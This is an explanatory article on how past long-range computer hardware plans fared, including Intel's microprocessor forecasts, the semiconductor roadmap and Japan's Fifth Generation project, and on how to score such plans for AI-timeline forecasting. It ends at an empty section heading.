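# How past long-range plans for computer hardware turned out, and how far to trust today's plans for AI hardware

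## What a long-range plan for computers contains

A long-range plan for computers is a published account of what computer hardware will be or do five or more years ahead. Governments, companies and research fields have written such plans since the 1960s. Some plans are forecasts of what the author expects to happen, and others are targets that the author wants other people to work towards. Many mix the two, and readers easily mistake a target for a forecast.

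The chip industry's own plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), shows how a plan can be mistaken for a forecast, because its tables give numbers for each year up to fifteen years ahead. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005) describes the roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go. That edition gave 2012 as the year when factories would start volume production on 450 mm wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The date came from an economic model, and the editors adopted it largely to get working groups started on the technical problems. They also coloured some cells red to mark values that nobody yet knew how to achieve in manufacturing, and warned readers not to treat those values as targets.

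Plans also differ in the kinds of claims they make. A component claim is about devices, such as the size of a transistor, the tiny electrical switch from which computers are built. A machine claim is about the measured properties of a finished computer, such as its speed or power draw. A use claim is about what people will accomplish with the machine, such as translating text. An adoption claim is that the machine will replace what is already on sale or win a lasting place beside it.

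One plan can contain several kinds of prediction. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, forecast 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 and also predicted home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". In their 1994 roadmap, American chip makers expected that by 2010 processors would have 800 million transistors, run at over two billion clock cycles a second and draw up to 180 watts. Burger and Goodman (1997), in *Billion-Transistor Architectures*, cite those figures and add that technology trends are generally easier to predict than their effects. If that is right, a plan can be correct about transistors but wrong about nearly all the uses people hoped for.

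### From a program to a chip

Suppose a shop wants the total of 1,000 prices. The prices sit in memory, which holds the computer's programs and data, and the processor does the adding. A programmer writes one line that means "add up the prices", but the processor cannot run that line. It can carry out only the operations in its instruction set, a fixed list that its designers built in. These operations include loading a number from memory, adding two numbers, storing a result, and jumping back to an earlier step. A program called a compiler translates the line into those operations. Here it produces a short loop that loads the next price, adds it to the running total, and repeats until the end of the list.

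The processor keeps time with an electrical signal that ticks at a steady rate, and the clock frequency is the number of ticks per second. At two gigahertz, or two billion ticks a second, a thousand additions at one tick each take half a millionth of a second. Fetching the prices can take far longer than adding them. The IEEE, an engineers' association, continued the ITRS under a new name, the IRDS. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) attributes most of total computing time to memory. A plan for faster arithmetic that leaves out memory therefore offers a smaller speedup than it seems to.

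Parallel processing means using several processors on one job at the same time. Suppose the job is to add 1,000 prices. If ten processors each add 100 prices and one of them then adds the ten subtotals, the job takes about as long as 110 additions instead of 1,000, so ten times the hardware makes it about nine times faster. With a thousand processors, the same method gains nothing, because one processor must still add a thousand subtotals. To gain speed, somebody has to rewrite the program so that the processors add their numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds.

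Other jobs cannot be split at all. If each item in a list holds the memory address of the next, no processor can find the fiftieth item until one has stepped through the first forty-nine. In 1997 Burger and Goodman collected rival designs for the processors of the following fifteen years. The designers who favoured putting many processors on a chip agreed that no compiler could split every task.

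### Why a new design needs new software

General-purpose hardware, also called stock hardware, means mass-produced processors that can run any program. Engineers design special-purpose hardware to run one language, one method or one kind of task faster or more cheaply. Graphics processors, now the main hardware for AI, began as special-purpose chips for drawing images.

The Lisp machine shows that specialisation in computers is a matter of degree. Lisp is a programming language that AI researchers used widely in the 1970s. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a piece of text or a list, so the computer has to keep checking which type it has. *LISP Machine Progress Report* (Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues, 1977) described a computer in which every item carried a five-bit label for its type next to a 24-bit address or value. The machine's microcode, the lowest layer of program inside the processor,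 read the label and converted between kinds of number without any instruction from the programmer. Another two bits per item let the machine store most lists as a run of neighbouring items, in half the usual space. The report called the underlying processor "very unspecialized", and nearly all the tailoring to Lisp was in the microcode.

Such a design has to pay for itself, and chips have high fixed costs. Burger and Goodman report that a fabrication plant cost about $2 billion in 1997, ten times as much as a decade before, and that checking and testing took 40 to 50 percent of the design cost of an Intel chip. The fixed cost per processor is much lower for a design that sells by the million than for one that sells by the thousand.

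A new machine also needs software. A compiled program consists of instructions for one kind of processor, and a processor with a different instruction set cannot execute it. At the least, somebody must write a new compiler and recompile every old program. Usually the new machine also needs its own operating system, debugging tools and libraries of ready-made routines. If the design requires a different way of programming, as a machine with a thousand processors does, recompiling does not help and people must rewrite the programs.

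Burger and Goodman placed seven proposed designs along a line, from enlarged versions of existing processors to a chip of hundreds of small tiles controlled by software. Designs further along departed more from current programming practice. They argued that the market would keep processors from moving towards the far end if buyers kept insisting that their old programs run. Designers of new machines knew about this problem. Greenblatt (1974), in *The LISP Machine*, listed among the project's goals a high degree of compatibility with the Lisp programs that colleagues already ran on the PDP-10, the large shared computer of the day.

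### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Almost all hardware plans are based on two regularities that people often confuse. Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost, while Dennard scaling describes how much heat those transistors give off.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, started from cost. A chip with few components wastes its package, and a chip with too many is likely to contain a flaw, so each component is cheapest at some number in between. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, and extended it by ten years. The count doubled every year along the line, which gave the 65,000 components for 1975. In 1975 Moore revised the pace to a doubling every two years, and the ITRS used the same pace in 2005. Over ten years,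 doubling every year multiplies the count by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32.

Dennard scaling takes its name from Robert Dennard of IBM, who with colleagues worked out in 1974 what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the derivation. Call the factor κ, typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next. Each transistor then needs 1/κ² of the area, about half, so κ² times as many fit. Each switches κ times faster, so the clock can run κ times faster. The wires are shorter, which cuts their capacitance (the charge they take up per volt) to 1/κ. Power per square millimetre is the product of the number of switching elements in that area, the capacitance of each, the clock frequency and the square of the voltage:

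κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

So a new generation brought twice the transistors and a clock 40 percent faster, with no more heat from each square millimetre. Existing programs ran faster without being rewritten.

The industry never followed the rule exactly. Chip makers held the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density rose even in years when voltage was falling. Dennard, Cai and Kumar found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006) that voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of transistor length.

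The rule broke down in the mid-2000s because lowering the voltage stopped saving power. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers must also lower the threshold, and a transistor with a low threshold leaks current when it is supposed to be off. By the 90-nanometre generation, with supply voltages of about 1 to 1.2 volts, Dennard and colleagues judged that leakage was already a significant part of total power in fast chips, and that lowering both voltages again would raise total power for the same performance. If the voltage stays fixed, the last term in the formula above becomes 1, so the product is κ² and power density doubles with every generation. The insulating layer inside the transistor had also become a problem, because it leaks badly once it is less than about seven atoms thick. The Shape of Code's *Dennard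 scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the halt to 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising, which undermined any roadmap that had counted on faster clocks.

Some engineers foresaw the problem. A 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, cited in the forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, gave guidelines for the years up to 2004 and included a subsection on the threshold voltage's failure to scale. Transistors kept shrinking after the breakdown, but fitting more of them on a chip no longer made the clock faster. Designers instead put several processors on one chip, which again raises the question of who rewrites the programs.

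Plans often name generations of chips by process node, as in "5 nm". The number originally meant half the distance from one metal line to the next in the chip's densest layer. Each generation cut that length to about 70 percent of the one before, which doubled the density, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half. According to the IEEE, some companies competing in the late 1990s began averaging in a second, smaller dimension, and later ones used only the smaller one. Eventually a new node's name was simply 70 percent of the old name, whatever the chip measured. By the original definition, the "5 nm" chips of 2020 were at 18 nm. A promise to reach "2 nm" by some year is therefore only a promise about a name, and a plan would need to give a figure such as transistors per square millimetre to make a component claim that somebody could check.

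### Four plans

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) in 1982, after a committee had planned it from 1979 to 1981. A new Tokyo institute, ICOT, was to run it for about ten years. According to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the goal was a prototype with a thousand processors that could perform 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The magazine *Creative Computing* (1984) told its readers to expect computers that converse in natural language and understand speech and pictures.

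The Lisp machine began at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where in 1974 Greenblatt proposed a single-user computer that would run very large Lisp programs and cost about $70,000. By 1977 Bawden and colleagues thought the machine would probably sell for $80,000, and they expected it to bring new organisations into serious AI research.

The Caltech engineer Carver Mead laid out plans for neuromorphic computers, which imitate neurons and synapses, in the late 1980s. The American defence research agency DARPA did so in 2008, and the European Union's Human Brain Project in 2013. All three promised machines that would keep memory beside computation, send signals as brief spikes, and perceive and learn using a small fraction of an ordinary computer's power.

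In 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association started the roadmap that became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), and in 1998 it invited the industries of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Each edition set out what chip makers would have to achieve over the next fifteen years to keep up with Moore's law.

The Japanese speed target was expressed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of an if-then rule. Compute! (1983) put the big computers of the day at no more than 100,000 inferences a second and an Apple II at about 100. ICOT's planners therefore wanted a new kind of machine, one that nobody had built, to run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than those big computers within a decade.

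The ITRS planned for stock hardware to keep improving, while the other three proposed a departure from it. The roadmap's success therefore made it harder for the others to succeed. A special-purpose machine that takes ten years to develop has to compete with the stock hardware available when it is finished. If transistor counts double every two years, that hardware has 32 times as many transistors as the hardware the machine's designers set out to beat.

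### Why AI forecasters read these plans

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Many timelines contain a hardware plan, even if the forecaster doesn't spell it out. The computation that a developer can put into a system is the budget multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, and the computation per dollar depends on future chips. If a forecaster thinks some ability needs 1,000 times more computation than a laboratory can afford today, and the budget and algorithms stay fixed, computation per dollar must double about ten times. That takes twenty years if each doubling takes two years, and thirty if each takes three. Budgets and algorithms also change, often faster than chips, so hardware is only one of the inputs. But forecasters can find published hardware plans with dates in them, and may be tempted to copy those dates.

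A long-range plan also has to account for electricity, since a data centre can draw only so much power. For about half a century, the number of computations per unit of energy doubled roughly every 1.6 years. After 2000, the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years. This cut the gain over a decade from about eighty times to about fourteen, so a forecast that extended the old trend from 2000 would have overestimated efficiency in 2010 by a factor of more than five.

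## How to score such a plan against what happened

A scorer has to decide which of the plan's sentences count as claims, what would make each claim true, and which machines to compare the plan with. Any of these decisions can change whether the plan counts as right or wrong, so the scorer should make them before looking up the results.

### From a document to a list of claims

The claims should come from the original document, because retellings change the numbers. In *Microprocessors circa 2000*, four Intel engineers (Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues, 1989) projected that a microprocessor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors on a one-square-inch die (the piece of silicon that becomes one chip). The die could hold several processors with a combined speed of over 2,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Soon afterwards, the trade press outlet Tech Monitor told readers to expect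 up to 100 million transitors around the turn of the century. Further down, the story gave 50 million for 2000 and 100 million for later. According to Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*, the Pentium 4 came out in November 2000 with 42 million. The engineers' figure was 19 percent too high, while the figure at the top of the press story was more than twice the actual count.

People at Intel also retold the prediction differently. Yu (1996), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, gave it as 700 MIPS on a die 1.2 inches along each side. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, gave it as over 750 MIPS on a one-inch die. According to Tech Monitor, Intel was planning four processors on the chip, each running at around 700 MIPS, which explains most of the gap between these speeds and 2,000 MIPS. Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor products group, expected in 1996 that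 a chip of 2000 would reach 2,400 MIPS. A prediction of 700 MIPS is less than a third of that figure, while 2,000 MIPS is only 17 percent below it.

The scorer then sorts the claims by the evidence they need. For a claim about components, such as Yu's prediction of lines 0.1 micron wide by 2006, a manufacturer's data sheet is usually enough. A claim about a whole machine, such as a clock of 4 GHz, requires a finished machine and a test that people still use. Claims about use are harder to score. Yu expected that graphics, sound and 3D images would "play a huge role", so the scorer has to decide what people would need to be doing with their computers for that to be true. Claims about adoption need sales figures, and they can be badly wrong even when the engineering goes as planned. While the Pentium was being designed, Intel expected to sell about three million in 1995, but Yu reports that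 shipments came close to 60 million.

Sorting also reveals duplicate claims. Yu's table gives speed both in MIPS and as a score on a benchmark called ISPEC95. In every column the MIPS figure is exactly 40 times the ISPEC95 score, so the two rows are one claim and should count once.

Each claim also needs a date, a threshold and a source that can settle it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used a language model to write forecasting questions from news articles, requires all three for every question. Old plans seldom meet this standard. Muehlhauser's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), found many forecasts from past forecasting exercises too imprecise to judge. For example, one forecast from 1983 was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms",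 but nobody had defined "large" or "significant". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same fault in past predictions about AI, which people mostly made informally and with fuzzy targets.

A vague claim can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same verdict. Yu predicted that by 2006 the supply voltage would fall "well below 1 V". TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists Intel's top desktop chip of that year at 1.34 volts, and Intel (2006) gave a range of about 1.04 to 1.3 volts for the notebook versions. A few slow, low-power notebook chips had reached 0.94 volts, but that is only slightly below 1 volt, so the claim was false on any reasonable reading.

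The threshold should also specify which chips count. *CPU Performance*, a 1994 magazine article, checked a curve of shrinking transistor dimensions that an IBM speaker had shown in 1977, and found it remarkably accurate for mass-produced microprocessors. The article excluded chips that sold by the dozen each month. If it had included them, the curve might have appeared to underestimate how fast transistors shrank.

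Forecasts and targets need separate lists, which can be awkward when one sentence contains both. Yu wrote that voltage would keep falling to well below one volt, and later in the same article that engineers needed "breakthroughs" to get it there. This was wrong as a forecast, but as a target it reflected a real problem that people went on to work on, much like the numbers in the ITRS.

A forecast can be accurate merely because the quantity was easy to predict, so the scorer needs to compare it with a baseline, usually an extension of the past trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such a baseline on the costs of 53 technologies. Their rule starts from the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at its average past rate. They applied the rule at past dates, using only the data up to each date, and measured its errors. In their model,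 each year's shocks accumulate, so errors grow with the number of years ahead, and a miss by a factor of two is worse after two years than after ten. They offer the rule as a benchmark for other methods and note that the accuracy of expert forecasts is very hard to assess.

The last choice is when to score the plan. The first scoring should be at the date the plan set for itself, but a second one some years later is useful because it separates claims that came true late from claims that never did.

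### Measures of error

The ratio error is the forecast divided by the actual figure. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means it was double the actual figure, and 0.5 means it was half. Percentage errors are more familiar, but they treat high and low forecasts unequally. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that swapping the forecast and the actual figure changes the percentage error. Even a forecast of zero is only 100 percent off, while a forecast that is too high can be off by any amount.

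Logarithms remove this bias:

log error = log₂(forecast ÷ actual)

The result is the error measured in doublings, so a forecast of twice the actual figure gets +1 and a forecast of half the actual figure gets −1. The formula fails if the actual figure is zero, for example if a company planned to sell a thousand machines and sold none. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' predictions of how many students complete a degree programme with the real numbers, and avoids this problem by adding one to both figures before dividing.

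A third measure is the error in implied annual growth:

annual growth = (end value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The scorer calculates the average yearly growth factor twice, once with the forecast as the end value and once with the actual figure, and compares the two. This makes short and long forecasts comparable. If the actual figure is four times a seven-year forecast, the actual yearly growth factor was 1.22 times the one the forecast implied. For a twenty-year forecast that misses by the same amount, the ratio is only 1.07.

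The Brier score grades a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Intel did not sell a 4 GHz chip by 2006, so somebody who in 1996 gave that a 70 percent chance would score 0.49, while somebody who gave it 30 percent would score 0.09. Always answering 50 percent earns 0.25.

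The Brier score rarely applies to old plans because they don't give probabilities. Yu wrote that performance "will have jumped" to 4 GHz, and nobody can tell whether that meant a 60 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. If a scorer fills in the missing probability, the resulting score measures the scorer's own guess.

### Intel's 1989 predictions for 1996

A table in Yu's 1996 article compares Intel's 1989 predictions with the actual 1996 figures for the Pentium Pro, then Intel's most advanced processor.

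| Claim for 1996 | Forecast | Actual | Ratio error | Log error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 8 million | 6 million | 1.33 | +0.42 |
| Side of the die | 0.8 inch | 0.7 inch | 1.14 | +0.19 |
| Line width | 0.35 micron | 0.35 micron | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clock frequency | 150 MHz | 200 MHz | 0.75 | −0.42 |
| Speed | 100 MIPS | 400 MIPS | 0.25 | −2.00 |

The forecast transistor count was 33 percent too high and the forecast clock speed was 25 percent too low. These misses are the same size on a log scale, so they cancel if the scorer averages them with their signs. The signed average shows whether a forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low, but the scorer needs to average the misses without their signs to measure how large they were.

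The starting point for calculating annual growth is the 486, which Intel introduced in 1989 with 1.2 million transistors and a 25 MHz clock. Intel's forecast implied that transistor counts would grow by 31 percent a year and clock speed by 29 percent. Transistor counts actually grew by 26 percent a year and clock speed by 35 percent.

Intel's engineers predicted transistor count better than an extrapolation of the past trend would have, but clock speed worse. From the company's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, to the 486 of 1989, the transistor count rose from 2,300 to 1.2 million. Seven more years at that average rate would have given nearly 14 million in 1996, more than twice the real number, so the engineers were right to expect a slowdown. The same method gives a clock speed of 208 MHz, which is almost exactly the real figure and closer than Intel's prediction of 150 MHz.

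The large miss was in speed, which was four times what the plan had forecast. The forecast of 100 MIPS at 150 MHz implied two instructions for every three clock ticks, but the Pentium Pro executed two per tick. The extra work per tick therefore accounted for a factor of three, and the faster clock for only 1.33. The engineers had been nearly right about the components but had greatly underestimated what designers would do with them. Yu attributes the extra speed to new circuit designs, better compilers and processors that execute several instructions at once.

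### Yu's 1996 predictions for 2006

For 2006, Yu's table lists 350 million transistors, lines 0.1 micron wide, a die 1.4 inches along each side, a 4 GHz clock and 20,000 MIPS. The article's closing paragraph gives 400 million transistors on a 1.7-inch die instead. The table is better to score because the main text agrees with it.

Intel sold very different processors in 2006, and the result depends heavily on which one the scorer picks.

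| Chip on sale in 2006 | Transistors | Ratio error | Clock | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 2 Extreme X6800 | 291 million | 1.20 | 2.93 GHz | 1.37 |
| Pentium Extreme Edition 965 | 376 million | 0.93 | 3.73 GHz | 1.07 |
| Dual-core Itanium 2 | 1.72 billion | 0.20 | 1.6 GHz | 2.50 |

Yu's forecast looks almost perfect when scored against the Pentium and poor when scored against the Itanium, a server chip. The Core 2 Extreme is the fairest match, since Yu was writing mainly about personal computers and this was Intel's fastest chip for them, despite its slower clock. Intel (2006) reported in a fact sheet that a Core 2 Duo at 2.66 GHz performed 40 percent better than a Pentium D at 3.6 GHz. By then clock frequency had become a poor measure of speed, and no one setting a threshold in 1996 would have allowed for that.

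Both of Yu's numbers are within half a doubling of the Core 2 Extreme's after ten years. Extending the trend from the 4004 to Yu's 1996 figures gives 140 million transistors, less than half the real number, so Yu's transistor forecast was much better. For the clock, the trend gives 4.1 GHz, about the same as Yu's forecast, but this result depends on the starting date. The 200 MHz Pentium Pro went on sale in November 1995, and using that date instead of 1996 gives 6.3 GHz.

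The forecast transistor count also combines two large errors that nearly cancelled. A die 1.4 inches along each side covers about 1,260 square millimetres, while TechPowerUp lists the Core 2 Extreme at 143. Yu's figures therefore implied about 0.28 million transistors per square millimetre, when Intel achieved about two million. The forecast die was almost nine times too large, and the forecast density was seven times too low. The forecast was a good guide to the number of transistors on a chip but a poor guide to the chip's size.

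Transistors shrank faster than Yu foresaw, but how much faster depends on whether "line width" means the size in a generation's name or its gate length, the length of the part of a transistor that switches the current. Slides from a lecture by Intel (2003) list both. They were each 0.35 micron for the generation of 1995, but for the 65-nanometre generation of 2005, Intel expected gates shorter than 35 nanometres. Yu's forecast of 0.1 micron was therefore about 1.5 times too wide by name and nearly three times too wide by gate length.

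The 20,000 MIPS figure should probably be left unscored. By 2006 Intel was quoting results on a newer benchmark with a different scale, so its score of 3,099 can't be compared with Yu's 500. The Core 2 Extreme has two processors, each able to complete up to four instructions per clock tick, so its maximum is 23,400 MIPS. Real programs run well below that maximum, and Intel's figures don't show how far below.

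### Hindsight and the date of scoring

People who know the outcome tend to loosen the threshold for counting a forecast as correct. Byte's *limits of computing* (1998) predicted the smallest transistors and fastest clocks of 2010. In 2011 its author found the predictions within the same order of magnitude as the real figures and called that "as close to a bullseye as one can hope for". Intel's 1989 speed forecast, which was four times too low, would also count as a bullseye by this standard. The author also said the article went back online because it had held up. Forecasters have little reason to republish failed forecasts, so the old forecasts that are easy to find will probably make past forecasting look more accurate than it was.

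Hindsight can affect whole sets of scores. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) placed teams of language-model agents in successive periods of the last fifty years and had a judge, who knew what came next, grade their foresight. The grades rose from run to run as hindsight influenced them, so nobody could tell from them whether the agents had learned anything. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) addresses this problem by separating two kinds of test. The first runs a detector of new research topics on the years 2017 to 2022, whose outcomes its developers already knew. The second uses sealed predictions about outcomes that nobody knows yet, and the paper bases any claim about future performance only on these. Scoring a plan from the 1980s is a test of the first, weaker kind. Fixing the thresholds first helps, but the scorer still knows the outcomes.

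Even an honest scorer can get different results depending on the year they check a forecast. Yu expected 900 MHz in 2000 and 4 GHz in 2006, which implies 2.4 GHz in 2004 if speeds grew by the same percentage each year. Intel already had a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, so the forecast would have looked too low by a factor of 1.6. In 2006, it was too high by a factor of 1.4 compared with the Core 2 Extreme.

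The 1989 claim about several processors on a chip looks better when scored at a later date, and a later date also changes the verdict on some of the rival designs that Burger and Goodman collected in 1997. In 1996 Yu conceded that Intel had instead built more parallelism into a single processor. A scorer in 2000 would have called the claim wrong, but Intel's first chips with two processors arrived in 2005, five years late, and chips with four followed in November 2006. The 1989 article had also said only that the chip "could" hold several processors, and Yu changed this to "would" when retelling the claim.

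In 2001, Gelsinger looked back at the 1989 forecast and concluded that Intel had clearly underestimated how fast clock speeds would rise. The 250 MHz it had predicted for 2000 was too low by a factor of at least five. The 2001 paper predicted a billion transistors and a clock speed of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Intel passed a billion transistors by 2006, but its processor list, which runs to the end of 2008, has nothing faster than 3.8 GHz.

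## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, 1982 to 1992

The Fifth Generation project's plan is easier to score than most because its planners wrote down numbers and dates before anybody had built a machine. The planning committee worked for the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry, and its members came from universities, government laboratories and firms such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. JIPDEC published their findings in *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The committee presented the plan to foreign researchers at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. In a summary issued the following March, JIPDEC (1982) still expected the machines to be in wide use in the 1990s.

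The committee believed that artificial intelligence was close to working and that slow computers were the main obstacle. Programs could already understand sentences, but only with small vocabularies and on narrow subjects. The committee gave three reasons for these limits. Researchers tended to lose interest once they had solved a problem in principle. Engineers had designed computers for numerical calculation, so AI programs ran slowly on them. And preparing the data and programs for a large experiment took a lot of work. To address the lack of speed, the committee wanted ICOT, the project's institute, to build fast reasoning machines early and give them to AI researchers.

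### Knowledge written as logic

The technical bet was that one notation, formal logic, could serve for storing knowledge, for writing programs and for designing the hardware. ICOT started from Prolog, a programming language from Europe in which a program is a list of facts and rules. Here is a small one about machinery:

```
contains(engine, pump).
contains(pump, valve).
part_of(X, Y) :- contains(Y, X).
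part_of(X, Y) :- contains(Y, Z), part_of(X, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third means "X is part of Y if Y contains X", and the fourth means "X is part of Y if Y contains some Z, and X is part of Z". Suppose a user asks whether the valve is part of the engine. The computer tries the third line, but finds no fact that the engine contains the valve. It then tries the fourth line. The engine contains the pump, so the computer checks whether the valve is part of the pump. It uses the third line again, finds the fact that the pump contains the valve, and answers yes.

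Each use of a rule in the engine example counts as one inference towards the planners' speed target. JIPDEC estimated that an inference took 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions on the computers of the day. A translation program would need a grammar and a dictionary written as rules too, with far more rules than the engine example. The planners wanted a great many processors working at once, each handling inferences directly.

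Prolog was a poor fit for the second part. It tries one rule at a time and undoes its work when a rule fails, which makes the search hard to divide among many processors. Project researcher Koichi Furukawa, whose summary Kahaner reprinted, called this lack of concurrency a serious problem inherent in Prolog. ICOT's researchers studied parallel logic languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain and by Ehud Shapiro in Israel. Their colleague Ueda then designed a simpler one, GHC, which became the basis for ICOT's main language, KL1.

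The example from earlier in which processors add prices in pairs takes two rules in KL1:

```
total(price(P), T)   :- true | T = P.
total(pair(L, R), T) :- true | total(L, A), total(R, B), T := A + B.
```

The part before the vertical bar is a test, called the guard, and here it always passes. Once a rule's guard passes, the computer uses that rule and permanently drops the alternatives. Suppose the prices are 3, 5, 2 and 7, grouped as two pairs inside a larger pair. The second rule replaces the original task with three smaller ones: find the total of the left half, find the total of the right half, and add the results. Two processors can each take one half. The addition needs both A and B, so it waits until they have values, and the programmer does not have to program the wait. Chikayama and Fujise (1998) describe this automatic waiting as a main reason parallel programs were much easier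 to write in KL1 than in ordinary languages. Each replacement of a task by smaller ones is called a reduction.

But if the computer commits to the third line of the engine program, it never reaches the fourth, and it wrongly concludes that the valve is not part of the engine. A KL1 programmer has to write the search through alternatives by hand. KL1 was therefore further from pure logic than Prolog was. The project had given up some of what made logic attractive so that its programs could run on many processors.

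### The money and the machines

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, paid for the whole project. By Kahaner's figures, it spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and 21 billion on the three after that. An eleventh year, for evaluation and improvement, cost a further 3.6 billion. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Burger and Goodman put the price of a single chip factory in 1997 at nearly five times that total.

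In the first stage ICOT built the PSI, a workstation that made one inference at a time and whose operating system was written entirely in an extended Prolog. The researchers programmed on it while they designed the parallel machines. The first PSI's processor filled more than ten circuit boards, and the second version's filled three. ICOT then linked PSI processors into a parallel machine called Multi-PSI. In the final stage it built the Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM, whose processor fitted on one board.

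PIM had five models because ICOT wanted to compare designs. According to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, the largest was the PIM/p, with up to 512 processors in clusters of eight that shared a memory. The machine spread work automatically within a cluster. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) explains that this saved programmers from writing code for it. The 1981 plan had expected the most powerful machines to be dataflow computers, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive. PIM's processors instead ran their own streams of instructions, with a few additions for KL1, such as labels for the type of each item, like those in the Lisp machine. KL1 kept part of the dataflow idea by automatically making operations wait for their inputs.

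The software was extensive. PIM's operating system, PIMOS, had about 133,000 lines of KL1, according to the German logician Wolfgang Bibel, who reviewed the project for ICOT. At its closing conference in June 1992, ICOT demonstrated programs that diagnosed faults in industrial plant and laid out circuits (*International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations*, 1992). ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* also lists programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving and biological databases.

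The table sets the main claims of the plan beside the position in 1992.

| Claim | Kind | Position in 1992 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Machine | 100 to 250 million on a simple test | Bottom of the range reached |
| Prototype with 1,000 processors | Machine | 512 in the largest machine | About half |
| Chips with ten million transistors around 1990 | Component | 1.2 million in Intel's 486 of 1989 | Too high by a factor of eight |
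| Translation with 100,000 words at 90 percent accuracy | Use | None among ICOT's listed achievements | Missed |
| Voice typewriter with 10,000 words | Use | None among ICOT's listed achievements | Missed |
| Go at the level of a first-grade amateur | Use | None among ICOT's listed achievements | Missed |
| Core computers of the 1990s | Adoption | Almost no economic effect | Missed |

ICOT claimed about 1,000 processors, but that was the total for all its parallel machines. The transistor forecast was about the chip industry, not ICOT's own work. It would look more accurate if compared with memory chips, which hold more transistors than processors do, but the planners wanted processors with that many transistors.

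### Whether PIM reached the speed target

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that PIM had met the target of 100 million inferences a second. An ICOT information sheet, *What is PIM?*, gives a higher figure for the PIM/p, about 250 million reductions a second. A KL1 reduction and a Prolog inference both apply one rule to one task, so the two counts are comparable, but the amount of work each reduction involves matters more.

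ICOT's figure comes from a test called "append", which joins two lists. The program applies the same rule to each item in the first list, with no searching and hardly any comparing, so joining a list of 1,000 items to another takes 1,001 reductions. The sheet equates 250 million reductions with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions, or about 14 instructions per reduction. The planners had assumed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, so 100 million inferences a second would have needed at least 10 billion instructions a second, nearly three times what the PIM/p could execute.

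That comparison is a little unfair to ICOT. The planners' figure for instructions per inference applied to the stock computers of 1981, and special hardware was built partly to lower that number. But append is about the easiest kind of inference, so the 14 instructions reflect the choice of test as well as the quality of the machine.

The figure of 250 million reductions a second was also calculated by multiplication and probably not measured. The sheet lists a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second for one processor and derives the full machine's speed from that, using about 490,000 for each of the 512 processors. A program runs at the combined speed only if it keeps every processor busy. ICOT reported that its applications ran from several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on one processor, but did not say how many processors each had used. To reach the lower target of 100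 million reductions a second on a PIM/p, a program had to run about 205 times faster than on one processor. An application that ran fifty times faster would have reached about 25 million.

Bibel's lower figure may allow for some of this. In Furukawa's summary, a board in the year 2000 would make 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a PIM board. That implies 200,000 a second for each one-processor PIM board, or about 100 million for 512 boards.

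ICOT reached the bottom of its target range on a favourable test and fell short of the top by a factor of four or more. This was still a large advance. The planners put the fastest machines of 1981 at 100,000 inferences a second, so reaching 100 million in ten years meant doubling the speed every year. Most of the gain came from using more processors, since one PIM processor was only about five times as fast as those older machines.

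### Translation, speech and a new industry

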